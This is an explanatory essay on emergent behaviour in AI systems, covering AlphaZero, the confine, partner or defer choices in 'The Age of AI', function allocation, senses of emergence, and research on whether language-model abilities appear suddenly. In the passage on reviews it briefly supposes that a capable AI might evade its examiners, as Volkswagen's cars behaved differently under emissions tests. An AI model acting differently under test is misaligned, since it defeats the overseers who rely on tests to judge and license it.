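# Emergent behaviour in AI systems, and who decides whether to confine them, work with them or defer to them

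## What is the question, and where does it come from?

Developers train most of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems in use today instead of programming their behaviour line by line. They choose a goal that a computer can measure, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system until it scores well. Systems built this way sometimes do things that their developers neither intended nor foresaw. The people who use these systems, or who live with the results, then have to decide how far to trust them with a given task. It is not obvious who gets to make that decision, or whether they can change their minds later.

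AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, is a simple example of an AI system learning behaviour that no person taught it. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave the program only the rules of chess, as they describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. It began with random moves and learned by playing against itself. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program built with human expertise, though it needed 5,000 specialised processors to generate the practice games. The finished AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72.

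### How training produces behaviour that nobody wrote

A model is a trained network that turns an input into an output, such as a chess position into a move or a question into an answer. The network contains a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. In the simplest kind of training, developers show the network an example whose right answer they already know. They measure how far the network's output is from that answer, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats with other examples, often millions of times. Afterwards the developers usually freeze the parameters and put the model into use.

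In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying actions, usually in a simulated environment, rather than by being shown correct answers. A rule called the reward function gives the results a numerical score, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely.

In AlphaZero's case the whole recipe fits in a paragraph. The network takes a board position and returns a set of probabilities **p**, one for each possible move, together with a single number *v*, its estimate of how the game will end. The program uses both to steer a search through possible continuations, and the search produces a revised set of move probabilities, **π**. AlphaZero picks its moves from these, for both sides, until the game is over. The rules of chess then supply the result *z*: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the parameters θ so as to make this quantity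 small:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term grows when the network predicts the result inaccurately. The second grows when the network's move probabilities differ from those produced by the search. The third discourages very large parameters, and the constant *c* sets how strongly. The adjusted network then plays the next batch of games, and the cycle repeats.

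That formula contains nothing specific to chess. Stockfish's programmers had built in point values for the pieces and measures of pawn structure and king safety. AlphaZero's designers specified only what counts as winning, and the program learned how to win through training. The same algorithm also learned Go and the Japanese game shogi, using a new network for each game.

Writers on reinforcement learning call a learner of this sort an agent, because it acts on its surroundings and gets a response. The word now more often means a model that has tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and takes a series of actions towards a goal. Somebody who asks such an agent to fix a faulty program does not tell it which files to open first. Leaving such choices to the agent makes it useful, and is also why it can behave in unexpected ways. If designers could write out the right behaviour for every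 situation, they would have little need of training, and AlphaZero could hardly have overtaken the experts' program if experts had dictated its moves.

### The argument of *The Age of AI*

*The Age of AI* (2021), by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, builds a general argument on cases like this one. Kissinger was a former US secretary of state, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Huttenlocher the dean of a computing college at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They hold that AI differs in kind from earlier machines, which needed exact inputs and gave exact outputs, because it is imprecise, able to learn, "dynamic" and "emergent". Dynamic here means that it changes as circumstances change, and emergent means that it can find solutions that are new to people. The word "emergent" also has other senses in this field.

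Kissinger and colleagues derive two sorts of ambiguity from these two qualities. First, an AI may work just as people expect and still produce results that nobody foresaw. Their account of halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers found with a trained model, seems to fit this case. The model identified a promising molecule, as the researchers had asked, but they could not say precisely why it killed bacteria. Second, an AI may act in a way that completely surprises people. Their example is AlphaZero, which was instructed to win at chess and developed a style that humans had never conceived.

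The AlphaZero example fits about as well under the first heading as under the second. DeepMind built AlphaZero to win, and it did; only its method was unexpected. The choice of heading depends on whether one had expectations about the result or about the method, and a test that checks only results will miss unexpected methods.

The claim that humans had never conceived such play is also too strong. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero had independently discovered all 12 of the openings most popular among human players. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and concentrated on the promising ones, which they called arguably a more "human-like" way to search. The Ringer (2018) likewise wrote that AlphaZero played more like a human than Stockfish did. By contrast, *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, a Wall Street Journal essay by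 the same three authors, reports that the chess grandmaster Garry Kasparov described the program as shaking the game "to its roots". We can safely say that nobody taught AlphaZero its style, but it is much less certain that the style was wholly foreign to human chess.

Kissinger and colleagues do see limits to how AI can surprise us. AlphaZero never moved a pawn backwards, because its code allowed only legal moves. An AI can pursue only the objective it has, and can take in only the kinds of input its designers built it to handle. Most AIs also don't learn while they are in use, so a self-driving car that has learned to stop at red lights will not suddenly start to run them. I think these limits are less reassuring than they seem.

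A programmer can write down the short list of legal chess moves, but an agent with a command line can do nearly anything the computer can. Even a network with frozen parameters can encounter a situation that nobody tested.

The question is what people should do with machines of this kind, and the book offers three options. People can confine an AI by limiting what it can reach, what it may do or what it may be used for. They can work with it as a partner, so that both contribute to the decision or the product. Or they can defer to it and let its judgement settle the matter. Kissinger and colleagues want people to choose task by task. They ask, for instance, whether an AI copilot should defer to a human in an emergency, or the human to the AI.

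The options can be combined, although the book's phrasing suggests that they are exclusive. A hospital might defer to a program by accepting its reading of a scan without a second opinion, while confining it tightly by giving it access only to scans. Many sensible arrangements probably look like this.

Such choices may matter little individually but matter a great deal together, so, in the book's words, they "cannot be made in isolation". One reason is competition. A company is unlikely to do without an AI capability that a rival is already using, so even an obviously desirable limit has to apply across a society, or across several. Kissinger and colleagues also worry that if a few models take over decisions that millions of people used to make separately, the weaknesses of those models will appear everywhere at once. In their Wall Street Journal essay, they favour a middle course between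 deferring to AI and resisting it, and propose a national commission to consider the matter.

Reviewers found much of this thin. Sutherlin (2023), reviewing *The Age of AI* for the military journal Joint Force Quarterly, asked how governments, universities and companies were supposed to establish the limits the book demands. Donald Williams, in a mostly favourable review for Strategic Studies Quarterly, thought the book's historical examples failed to show that AI is unlike every earlier technology. *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, objected that the book passes quickly over bias and sidesteps the debate on transparency. It also raised a problem with the book's proposal to license AI systems once they pass tests. Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests because the company had made them behave differently under test, and a capable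 AI might evade its examiners too.

The harshest review came from Meredith Whittaker and Lucy Suchman in The American Prospect (2021). They noted that most of the book's examples, including AlphaZero, come from Google or companies it bought, and that the book hardly mentions AI's harm to workers and the climate. Their main objection was that the book treats the spread of AI as inevitable when the public can still decide whether to adopt it. Schmidt's business interests do not make the three options wrong. The objection about inevitability is more damaging, because choosing how to use AI is a much narrower choice if not using it has already been ruled out.

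### An older problem in engineering

Engineers and psychologists had been working on Sutherlin's "how" for seventy years before the book appeared. They call it function allocation, the division of tasks between people and machines. In March 1951 ten psychologists delivered a report on air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), to the US Air Navigation Development Board. In it they asked, "What should men do and what should machines do?"

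Part of the answer was a list of 11 comparisons between humans and machines, which de Winter and Dodou (2011) reproduce in full in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. It listed humans as better at noticing faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. It also listed them as better at storing very large amounts of information for long periods, which shows the list's age. Machines were listed as better at responding quickly and precisely, doing routine work, deduction and computation, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, and doing many things at once.

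Taken literally, the list implies that each function should go to whichever side, human or machine, performs it better. But the list of things machines do better keeps growing, as Fitts's group anticipated when they warned that they could not foresee what machines people would build. Under the literal rule, each addition moves another task from humans to machines without further argument. Kissinger and colleagues come close to the same rule when they write that failing to apply an AI that outperforms humans may come to look "perverse or even negligent", although they would allow the AI to serve as an adjunct to human effort.

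De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory that explains how people have divided tasks, not as a guide to how they should. Its critics complain that it leaves out job satisfaction, the organisation around the worker, and tasks that either a person or a machine could do acceptably. The deepest objection De Winter and Dodou discuss comes from the researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who deny that a machine can take over a human's function and leave everything else unchanged. Automation creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often ones nobody anticipated. On this view, the combination of person and machine can produce surprises even when the machine does exactly what its designers intended.

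In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated underwater machines, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank replaced the either-or choice with a scale of ten levels of automation. At the first level the human does the whole job. At the fifth the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves; at the sixth it goes ahead unless the human stops it in time. At the tenth the computer does the job if it decides the job should be done, and tells the human only if it decides the human should know. The scale measures who decides and acts, not how much the machine can reach, so confinement has no obvious place on it. Partnership covers most of the middle, and deference lies towards the top.

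### Two kinds of control

Both the list and the scale presuppose a designer who divides up the work beforehand. De Winter and Dodou describe a later shift among engineers towards dynamic allocation, in which a task can pass between human and machine while the system is running. A person or a piece of software then has to determine when to hand the task over.

A person might control an action itself, or the allocation decision, which is whether a task is confined, shared or handed over in the first place. Someone can have one kind of control without the other. Suppose a landlord installs an automatic heating system that lets the tenant raise or lower the temperature by two degrees but doesn't let her switch it off and run the heating by hand. She has some control over the action but none over the allocation. Her neighbour owns his flat, has the same system and never touches it. The system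 makes every decision about his heating, but he can go back to the manual dial whenever he likes, as long as the dial is still there and he remembers how to use it.

If we judged control by how often a person presses the buttons, the tenant would seem to be in charge. Kissinger and colleagues write that individuals and societies will have to decide which parts of life to reserve for human intelligence and which to hand over to AI or share with it. Their claim puts everyone in the neighbour's position, but a patient whose hospital has bought a diagnostic program, or an employee whose firm has automated its promotions, may be much closer to the tenant's.

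## What does emergence mean when it is said of an AI system?

The word "emergent" has at least five senses when it is said of an AI system, and only some of them limit what anyone can know in advance. People often use it to mean that nobody can have any idea what the system will do. The difference matters to the neighbour who owns his heating system, because he can decide sensibly whether to keep using it only if he has some idea of what it will do.

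All five start from the ordinary fact that a whole can have properties its parts lack. In *Emergence*, a long review of the concept across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) gives the example of a piece of gold, which is shiny even though a single gold atom is not. He treats having such new properties as what defines emergence. He adds that nobody has established whether other features associated with emergence, such as unpredictability and sudden change, are necessary or sufficient for it.

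By that standard nearly everything is emergent. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, notes that even filing cabinets and decks of cards have properties their parts don't. Every AI system qualifies too, since no single parameter can do what the whole system does. Each of the five senses adds a further condition.

### Strong and weak emergence

In *Strong and weak emergence* (2006), Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, calls a property strongly emergent when nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from the facts about the parts. He thinks the only clear case is consciousness, the fact that there is something it feels like to be a person. He argues that a colour-blind scientist could know every physical fact about the brain and still be unable to deduce what seeing red is like.

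That argument concerns experience, not behaviour. Anyone with a network's parameters, its input, any random numbers it draws and enough time could work out its output by arithmetic. Chalmers himself counts the behaviour of neural networks as deducible, "perhaps with great difficulty".

He calls a property weakly emergent if it is unexpected, given the principles that govern the parts. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, gives a stricter definition that doesn't mention anyone's expectations. It covers systems made of small parts, with a rule for how each part changes from one moment to the next. A large-scale property of such a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the outside conditions, including the starting state, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step. Bedau intends this as a fact about the system, not about human ignorance, because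 even a being that calculated unimaginably fast would have to go through the steps.

### A glider, step by step

The standard illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. Time moves in steps, and at each step two rules apply to all the cells at once:

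- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.
- A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive. Otherwise it dies.

Here is what happens to one pattern of five living cells, with living cells shown as # and dead ones as dots:

```
Step 0     Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
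# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At step 0 the living cell in the top row and the one at the left end of the third row each have only one living neighbour, so they die. The other three living cells have two or three living neighbours and survive. Two dead cells have exactly three living neighbours: the one at the left end of the second row, and the one just below the middle of the line of three. Both come alive, which gives the pattern at step 1.

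Each later step also kills two cells and brings two to life. By step 4 the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell further right. If nothing is in its way, it repeats this cycle forever. People call it a glider, although no cell moves and the rules don't include shapes or motion.

Chalmers uses gliders as a clear case of weak emergence because they are unexpected but deducible. By Bedau's definition, a lone glider is a poor example. Anyone who has worked through the four steps above can tell that after four million steps it will be a million cells down and a million to the right, without simulating the rest. The facts Bedau counts as weakly emergent are harder to work out, such as whether a random scatter of living cells will soon produce a glider.

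Another of his examples is the R pentomino, which also starts with five living cells. It grows irregularly, throwing off debris and gliders. As far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, the only way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps. Conway proved that patterns in Life can carry out any computation, so no method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle.

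Bedau concedes that there is usually no proof that a particular pattern lacks a shortcut, so most claims of weak emergence rest on empirical evidence. He also accepts that his definition covers many dull facts. *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, a later revision of his account, narrows the definition by requiring that the large-scale pattern be compressible, meaning that it can be described more briefly than by listing every detail. Mere randomness therefore no longer counts.

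### A shorter description

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses the word in another sense, reserving it for systems that allow a new, compressed description that predicts their behaviour without the small details. For example, "a shape that moves one cell diagonally every four steps" predicts a glider's future without mentioning the cells that live and die along the way. Similarly, an engineer can predict how water flows from mass and pressure, without tracking any molecule. Scientists call it coarse-graining when they replace many small details with a few large-scale quantities that still predict what the system will do.

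Krakauer and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complex systems research, trace the idea of emergence to the physicist Philip Anderson and his 1972 slogan "more is different". Anderson accepted that large collections of particles obey the same basic laws as single ones, but he denied that anyone could simply extrapolate from a few particles to the whole. He held that each level of complexity needs laws of its own. His account does not require the change between levels to be sudden.

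Weak emergence in Bedau's sense means that no shortcut leads from the rules to the behaviour. Coarse-graining does supply a shortcut, but the two are compatible because people can discover a shortcut by observation without deriving it from the rules. In Bedau's example, one runs thousands of random Life grids, counts how many soon produce a glider, and states the frequency as a small law.

### Scale and surprise

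Researchers who study large language models, which are networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, mostly use "emergence" differently. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In their 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci report that academics use this definition most, though researchers dispute how sudden such abilities are.

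The philosopher Vladimír Havlík has a good objection to defining emergent abilities as those that larger models have and smaller ones lack. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), he imagines that developers had only ever built large models. Those models would have the same abilities, from the same internal causes, but nobody could call the abilities emergent because there would be no smaller models to compare them with. The definition describes a difference between models and doesn't explain how any one of them works.

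In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed a test for emergence in simulated creatures, based on design, observation and surprise. A designer writes down how the parts interact, and an observer who knows this design describes what the whole system does. If the behaviour still surprises the observer, the system passes. Ronald and Sipper (2001) admit that people are easily surprised, so they ask how hard the observer has to work to connect the design with the behaviour.

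Chalmers says that an interesting property shows this kind of emergence when it was not among the designer's goals. He borrows the example of a computer operating system that becomes overloaded at around 35 users, although the number 35 appears nowhere in its design. On this account, AlphaZero's style of chess was emergent, but its winning was not, because its designers were aiming for that. Kissinger and colleagues use the word for solutions that are new to people, so their sense also depends on an observer.

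### Is it only learning?

Krakauer and colleagues think most talk of emergence in language models describes only learning, or closely related processes such as inference and compression. They argue this by contrasting two kinds of system.

Emergence in physics and chemistry has been called "knowledge-out". Many simple, nearly identical parts follow simple rules, and together they produce complex order. The electrical properties of a quartz crystal, for instance, come from the way its silicon and oxygen atoms bond, and no one designed or trained the atoms to produce them.

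Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which take their complexity from complex surroundings. Training adjusts each of a language model's parameters to fit an enormous body of human writing. If the model then produces grammatical sentences, training may have built in that ability much as a programmer would have. Sudden improvement doesn't prove that the ability is emergent. A program that lacks its final loop starts working as soon as someone adds it, and explaining that doesn't require the idea of emergence.

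Krakauer and colleagues don't rule out emergence in knowledge-in systems. They ask for evidence from inside the network, and list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- Scaling: adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new organisation that has a simpler description, as when enough birds form a flock.
- Criticality: the organisation changes rapidly when some quantity passes a threshold, as when water freezes.
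- Compression: the system forms a condensed internal representation of its data and makes use of it.
- Novel bases: the system discovers a small set of building blocks, an internal "alphabet", from which it can put together a great variety of things. Red, green and blue light do this for the colours on a screen.
- Generalisation: what the system learned for one task enables it to do different ones. Groups of brain cells that map physical space, for example, also help to process information that has nothing to do with space.

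Language models fit these conditions unevenly. Physicists who study freezing can vary one quantity, the temperature, but the "scale" of a language model combines billions of parameters with a vast quantity of text. For compression, the best-known candidate is a network that other researchers trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside the network, although nobody had shown it the board. A later study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics". Krakauer and colleagues call the finding only possible emergence, and they consider the evidence weak that the network relied on the representation to predict moves.

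"At least some" is a loose standard, but the demand for a coarse-grained description is stricter. Berti and colleagues adopt that demand and break it into three checks: whether some compact mechanism inside the network tracks the ability, whether interfering with the mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether someone who understands the mechanism can ignore the individual parameters. Nobody has yet run these checks on most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued, so the verdict "only learning" is largely unproven as well.

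Havlík defends the word "emergence". Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic on the signals it receives, and only the whole network, not any single neuron or layer, recognises cats. Designers also cannot work out from the neurons and the data which abilities training will produce. He borrows Bedau's phrase "underivability except by simulation" and suggests that "realisation" would be a better word than simulation for networks, because the way to find out what a network will learn is to train it. He also cites an experiment in which changing a single starting parameter by about 0.0000000001 could alter the outcome of training as much as choosing all the starting parameters afresh.

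This is a reasonable case for weak emergence, but it doesn't address the complaint about coarse-graining. Both sides can be right, because training can put an ability into a network even if nobody could have known that it would without doing the training. The ability is then both learned, which describes where it came from, and weakly emergent, which describes how people can find out about it.

Havlík goes further and says that predicting a model's abilities in advance is probably impossible. That is harder to support, because Bedau knew of no proof that prediction is impossible even for five cells on a grid, and a network is far more complicated. Some results of training also follow simple trends. Havlík himself notes that larger models got better at predicting the next word in a smooth and regular way.

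### Adding numbers and evolving creatures

Adding three-digit numbers is a much-cited example from language models. According to figures that Krakauer and colleagues repeat, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. By the scale definition this ability is emergent, unless a finer measurement shows gradual improvement instead of a jump. It is not strongly emergent, because each answer follows from the parameters by arithmetic. It is probably weakly emergent, if there was no way to work out from the training text and the network's design that the largest model would be able to add.

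Whether coarse-graining applies depends on how the network adds. If it adds column by column and carries, a short description predicts its answers to sums nobody has tried. If it relies on thousands of special cases, there may be no such description. The network could score 80% either way. The result might surprise someone who had seen only the smaller models, but not someone who has just read the figures.

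Bedau uses a computer model by Norman Packard as an example of a group of agents that organises itself. Simulated creatures move around a grid looking for resources, and those that find enough survive and reproduce. Their genes determine how they react to their surroundings and can mutate during reproduction. In one version, every creature also carries a gene for its own mutation rate. If the rate is too high, random new strategies keep flooding the population, and if it is too low, the population gets stuck with the strategies it already has.

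No rule set a suitable mutation rate for the population, but over many generations the rates fell and clustered between roughly 0.001 and 0.01, the border between those two conditions, and the creatures became better at gathering resources. The experimenters then scrambled the genes that controlled every creature's behaviour. Mutation rates rose sharply while the population adapted again, then fell.

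Nothing here is strongly emergent, since the program generates all of it. Bedau counts the pattern as weakly emergent because he sees no way to get it from the program's rules except by running them. The pattern also has a coarse-grained description, in which mutation rates move towards the level that balances new strategies against proven ones. That description is enough to predict the general course of events without following any single creature. The scale definition doesn't apply, because nobody compared a smaller model with a larger one. The pattern hardly surprised the researchers, who had predicted it from earlier experiments with fixed mutation rates.

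The two cases share little beyond weak emergence, so someone told only that both are "emergent" would learn very little about what to expect from either. Language-model agents can also organise themselves, for example by settling on shared conventions that nobody gave them, as Berti and colleagues report. Each member of such a group is itself a trained network whose behaviour is hard to foresee.

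### Which senses matter for control

Anyone deciding whether to confine an AI system or defer to it can ignore strong emergence, because the system's behaviour follows from its parts. The scale sense of emergence matters mainly to developers about to train a larger model, because they can't assume that their tests of the smaller model will cover the larger one.

The same behaviour can surprise some people more than others, so surprise affects their control unequally. An error may astonish a hospital's doctors even though the program's developer has seen it many times. The remedy here is to tell the doctors about the error, since they will be less surprised as they learn more. But people can also become less surprised because they get used to a system, without getting any better at predicting it.

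If a system's behaviour is weakly emergent, people may not be able to know what it will do until somebody has run it. They can still choose where to run it first, and a sealed test is a better place than a hospital ward. But Bedau's definition implies a limit on such tests, because deriving what a system will do requires the outside conditions as well as the rules. For a system that is open to the world, those conditions include every accidental influence that reaches it. Testers can sample the narrow range of inputs to a program that only reads scans fairly well, but an agent on the open internet encounters whatever other people have put there, and testers can try only a small part of that.

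A coarse-grained description would help most, since it would let people predict behaviour in cases they had never tried. Krakauer and colleagues say that such descriptions provide "levers for control and design". For most of what language models can do, nobody has yet shown that such a description exists, so people deciding how far to trust a model still depend heavily on trial runs.

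## Do new abilities really appear suddenly, and can they be forecast?

Trial runs would be much more useful if developers could test a small, cheap model to learn what a large one will be able to do. They can already predict a large model's loss fairly well this way. Loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text, and it falls along smooth curves, called scaling laws, as developers add parameters, text and computing power. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether particular abilities, such as adding numbers, follow comparable curves.

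### The claim of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) accepted that the loss falls smoothly as scale grows more than ten-million-fold, but they collected dozens of abilities that did not seem to improve smoothly. They plotted the test scores of several families of models against the computation used to train them. Typically, the smaller models did no better than guessing across a wide range of sizes, and then the scores climbed well above chance. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and versions of Google's LaMDA did so until they reached 68 billion.

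Three-digit addition is the best-known case. Accuracy rose from 1% to 8% to 80% in models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters, figures that Berti and colleagues credit to a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues. If a developer had seen only the two smaller models and assumed that every doubling in size would add the same number of percentage points, she would have forecast about 30% for the largest.

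Wei and colleagues thought better training data might produce an ability in a smaller model, so they did not claim that an ability requires a fixed model size. They also warned that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress. On six tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answers and found that it was already falling in small models whose scores were still at chance. But they could not use the loss to predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply.

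### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned that warning into a general objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. Many tests give credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent of one another, then an answer of *L* tokens is entirely right with probability *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p* to the power *L*. For an answer of ten tokens this gives:

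| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

The model makes steadily fewer mistakes, while its score under all-or-nothing marking rises about twentyfold.

To connect this with the size of the model, Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters, *N*. The probability of a correct token is *e* raised to minus the loss, so:

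$$p = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} \approx p^{L} = e^{-L(N/c)^{\alpha}}$$

Here *c* and α are constants for a family of models, and α is negative. The researchers admit that mistakes are not independent, since one wrong carry can make the next digit wrong too, but they think the approximation is good enough to reproduce the published jumps.

The formula does rather well on three-digit addition. Fitting it to the two smaller models' scores of 1% and 8% gives roughly 70% for the model with 175 billion parameters, much closer to the actual 80% than the developer's 30%. The jump therefore looks much less mysterious, although two data points are little to base a forecast on, and the rounding of the 1% figure alone could move the result between about 63% and 81%.

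Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having four sizes of GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The jump appeared when they counted only perfect answers, but the improvement was smooth when they counted how many tokens in the same answers needed correcting. With many more questions, they also found that even the smallest models beat chance. It is easy to miss this with a short test. A model that gets each token right half the time will get a ten-token answer right about once in 1,000 attempts, so it will probably score zero on 100 questions.

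Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests from many contributors. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on it appeared under just two ways of scoring. One requires the answer to match the correct text exactly. The other applies to multiple-choice questions and gives full marks if the model rates the correct option above the rest, and otherwise nothing, so a shift in probability from 49% to 51% can turn a failure into a success. Schaeffer and colleagues note that many tasks were also scored in other ways and that the jumps did not show up under those scores, so the 92% is unlikely to reflect only how common the two scores are. When they rescored LaMDA by the probability it gave to the correct option, its jumps disappeared.

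### Jumps that survive gentler scoring

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought this work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. Berti and colleagues raise several objections, including that counting wrong tokens may be a poor way to find out whether a model can add. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also point out that a logarithmic scale makes one of the supposedly smooth graphs look smoother than it is. On that graph, accuracy still rises from under 10% to nearly 100% by the largest model.

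Some jumps remain when the scoring gives partial credit. Wei and colleagues had found such jumps in French-to-English translation and in converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. Du and colleagues (2024) tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on two large multiple-choice exams. They scored each model by the probability it gave to the right option, much as Schaeffer and colleagues had done with LaMDA, and still found jumps.

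Gu and colleagues (2025) found a jump in the loss itself, which is a continuous measure. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, the model memorised almost none of the facts, even after training on each one thousands of times. Above a certain share it started to learn them, and there was a similar threshold for model size. They attribute this to the network's limited capacity, which they say training uses for whatever lowers the loss most, leaving rare facts unlearned until there is capacity to spare.

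How to score a model depends on what the score is for. A pharmacist who asks a model to calculate a dose gains nothing from an answer with three of four digits right, so for her the difference between 8% and 80% is real. A developer who wants to see the improvement coming should use a measure that gives partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that many jumps follow from the arithmetic of long answers and could have been anticipated, but "mirage" is too strong a word for the other jumps.

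### The part that chance plays

Most studies of scale train a single model of each size. But the result of each run also depends on a number called the seed, which fixes the random starting parameters and the order of the examples. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same small networks repeatedly with different seeds. In their main experiment, they trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 runs for each size.

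At many sizes, the runs split into a group that did well on the longer sums and a group that did badly, even though runs of the same size differed only in their random seed. A graph with one run per size can therefore show a jump or a steady climb, depending on the seeds. Across all 200 runs, the share that got more than 20% of the sums right grew gradually with size, except for an abrupt jump between two and three layers.

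Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they switched to a continuous score based on the worst-predicted token in each answer, so the split is not just a product of strict scoring. Size still mattered, since networks with a single layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were. But the minimum size needed was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

Because training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, Zhao and colleagues instead took two models from the Qwen family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset part of their final layers to random values, and retrained each 80 times on news articles mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's runs scored either near zero or at least 25%, while the larger model consistently scored around 25% or better. Since guessing among four options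 also gives 25%, the split mainly reflects whether a model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. It does not show that knowledge or reasoning arrives in the same way.

In a third experiment, small networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, only one of which is correct English. On new sentences that told the rules apart, most of the six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. This result is more troubling for anyone who relies on tests, because nobody could have told from the training examples alone which rule a network had learned.

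Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They used five sizes of Pythia, a set of public models whose developers saved copies (checkpoints) throughout training. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts each. In one task, the model read a sequence that ended in 9, then the same sequence without its last item, and had to supply the 9. All ten models at each of the 160 million and 410 million sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between starts.

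These models contain components called attention heads, which set how much weight each earlier token gets when the model predicts the next one. Around the time of the jump, certain heads stopped spreading their weight almost evenly and began concentrating it in a clear pattern. In the repetition task, one head concentrated its weight on the previous token and another on the token to be copied.

To test whether such patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the first checkpoint that had the ability and the one just before it. They ran the earlier checkpoint with attention patterns copied from the later one, one head at a time, and picked out the 16 heads that helped most. With all 16 patterns in place, the earlier checkpoint could do most of what the later one could, so the rest of the network must have been nearly ready. In artificial tasks where they knew the correct pattern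 in advance, nudging the heads towards it made learning smooth and almost immediate.

That is good causal evidence, but it comes from tiny models. The largest has less than 1/400 as many parameters as the largest GPT-3, and the main tests used one prompt per task. The results don't establish that an ability like writing a working program also appears only once a few attention patterns have formed.

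### Forecasts from the loss and from other models

One forecasting method goes by way of the loss. The usual scaling law for a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training text is:

$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

*E* is the part of the loss that scaling up cannot remove. Developers estimate the five constants from small models, then enter the size of the model they plan to build. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, did this with models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the result at 268 million. The forecast was accurate only when they had tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size. With four combinations, they could see no law to extrapolate. They warn that even careful extrapolation compounds small errors, so the method becomes less reliable the further ahead a developer looks.

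Predicting abilities from loss is harder. Du and colleagues found several exams on which models of all sizes stayed near chance until their loss fell below a certain value, then improved abruptly. If that held generally, anyone who could forecast the loss could also forecast the ability. Elhady and colleagues (2025) found an exception. They trained the model Llama 2 further on Basque text, once alone and once with 20% English mixed in. The two versions ended up predicting Basque almost equally well, but the one trained on the mix jumped eight points on the tests between steps 2,000 and 4,000 of training, while the other never made a similar jump.

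Lourie and colleagues assume that models with the same loss have the same abilities as long as their training data is the same. That condition would reconcile these results, because the two Basque models had different training data. A developer who changes the data for her next model therefore can't count on the old relation between loss and ability. She also can't locate a threshold that no model has yet crossed. In earlier work that Lourie and colleagues cite, as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale.

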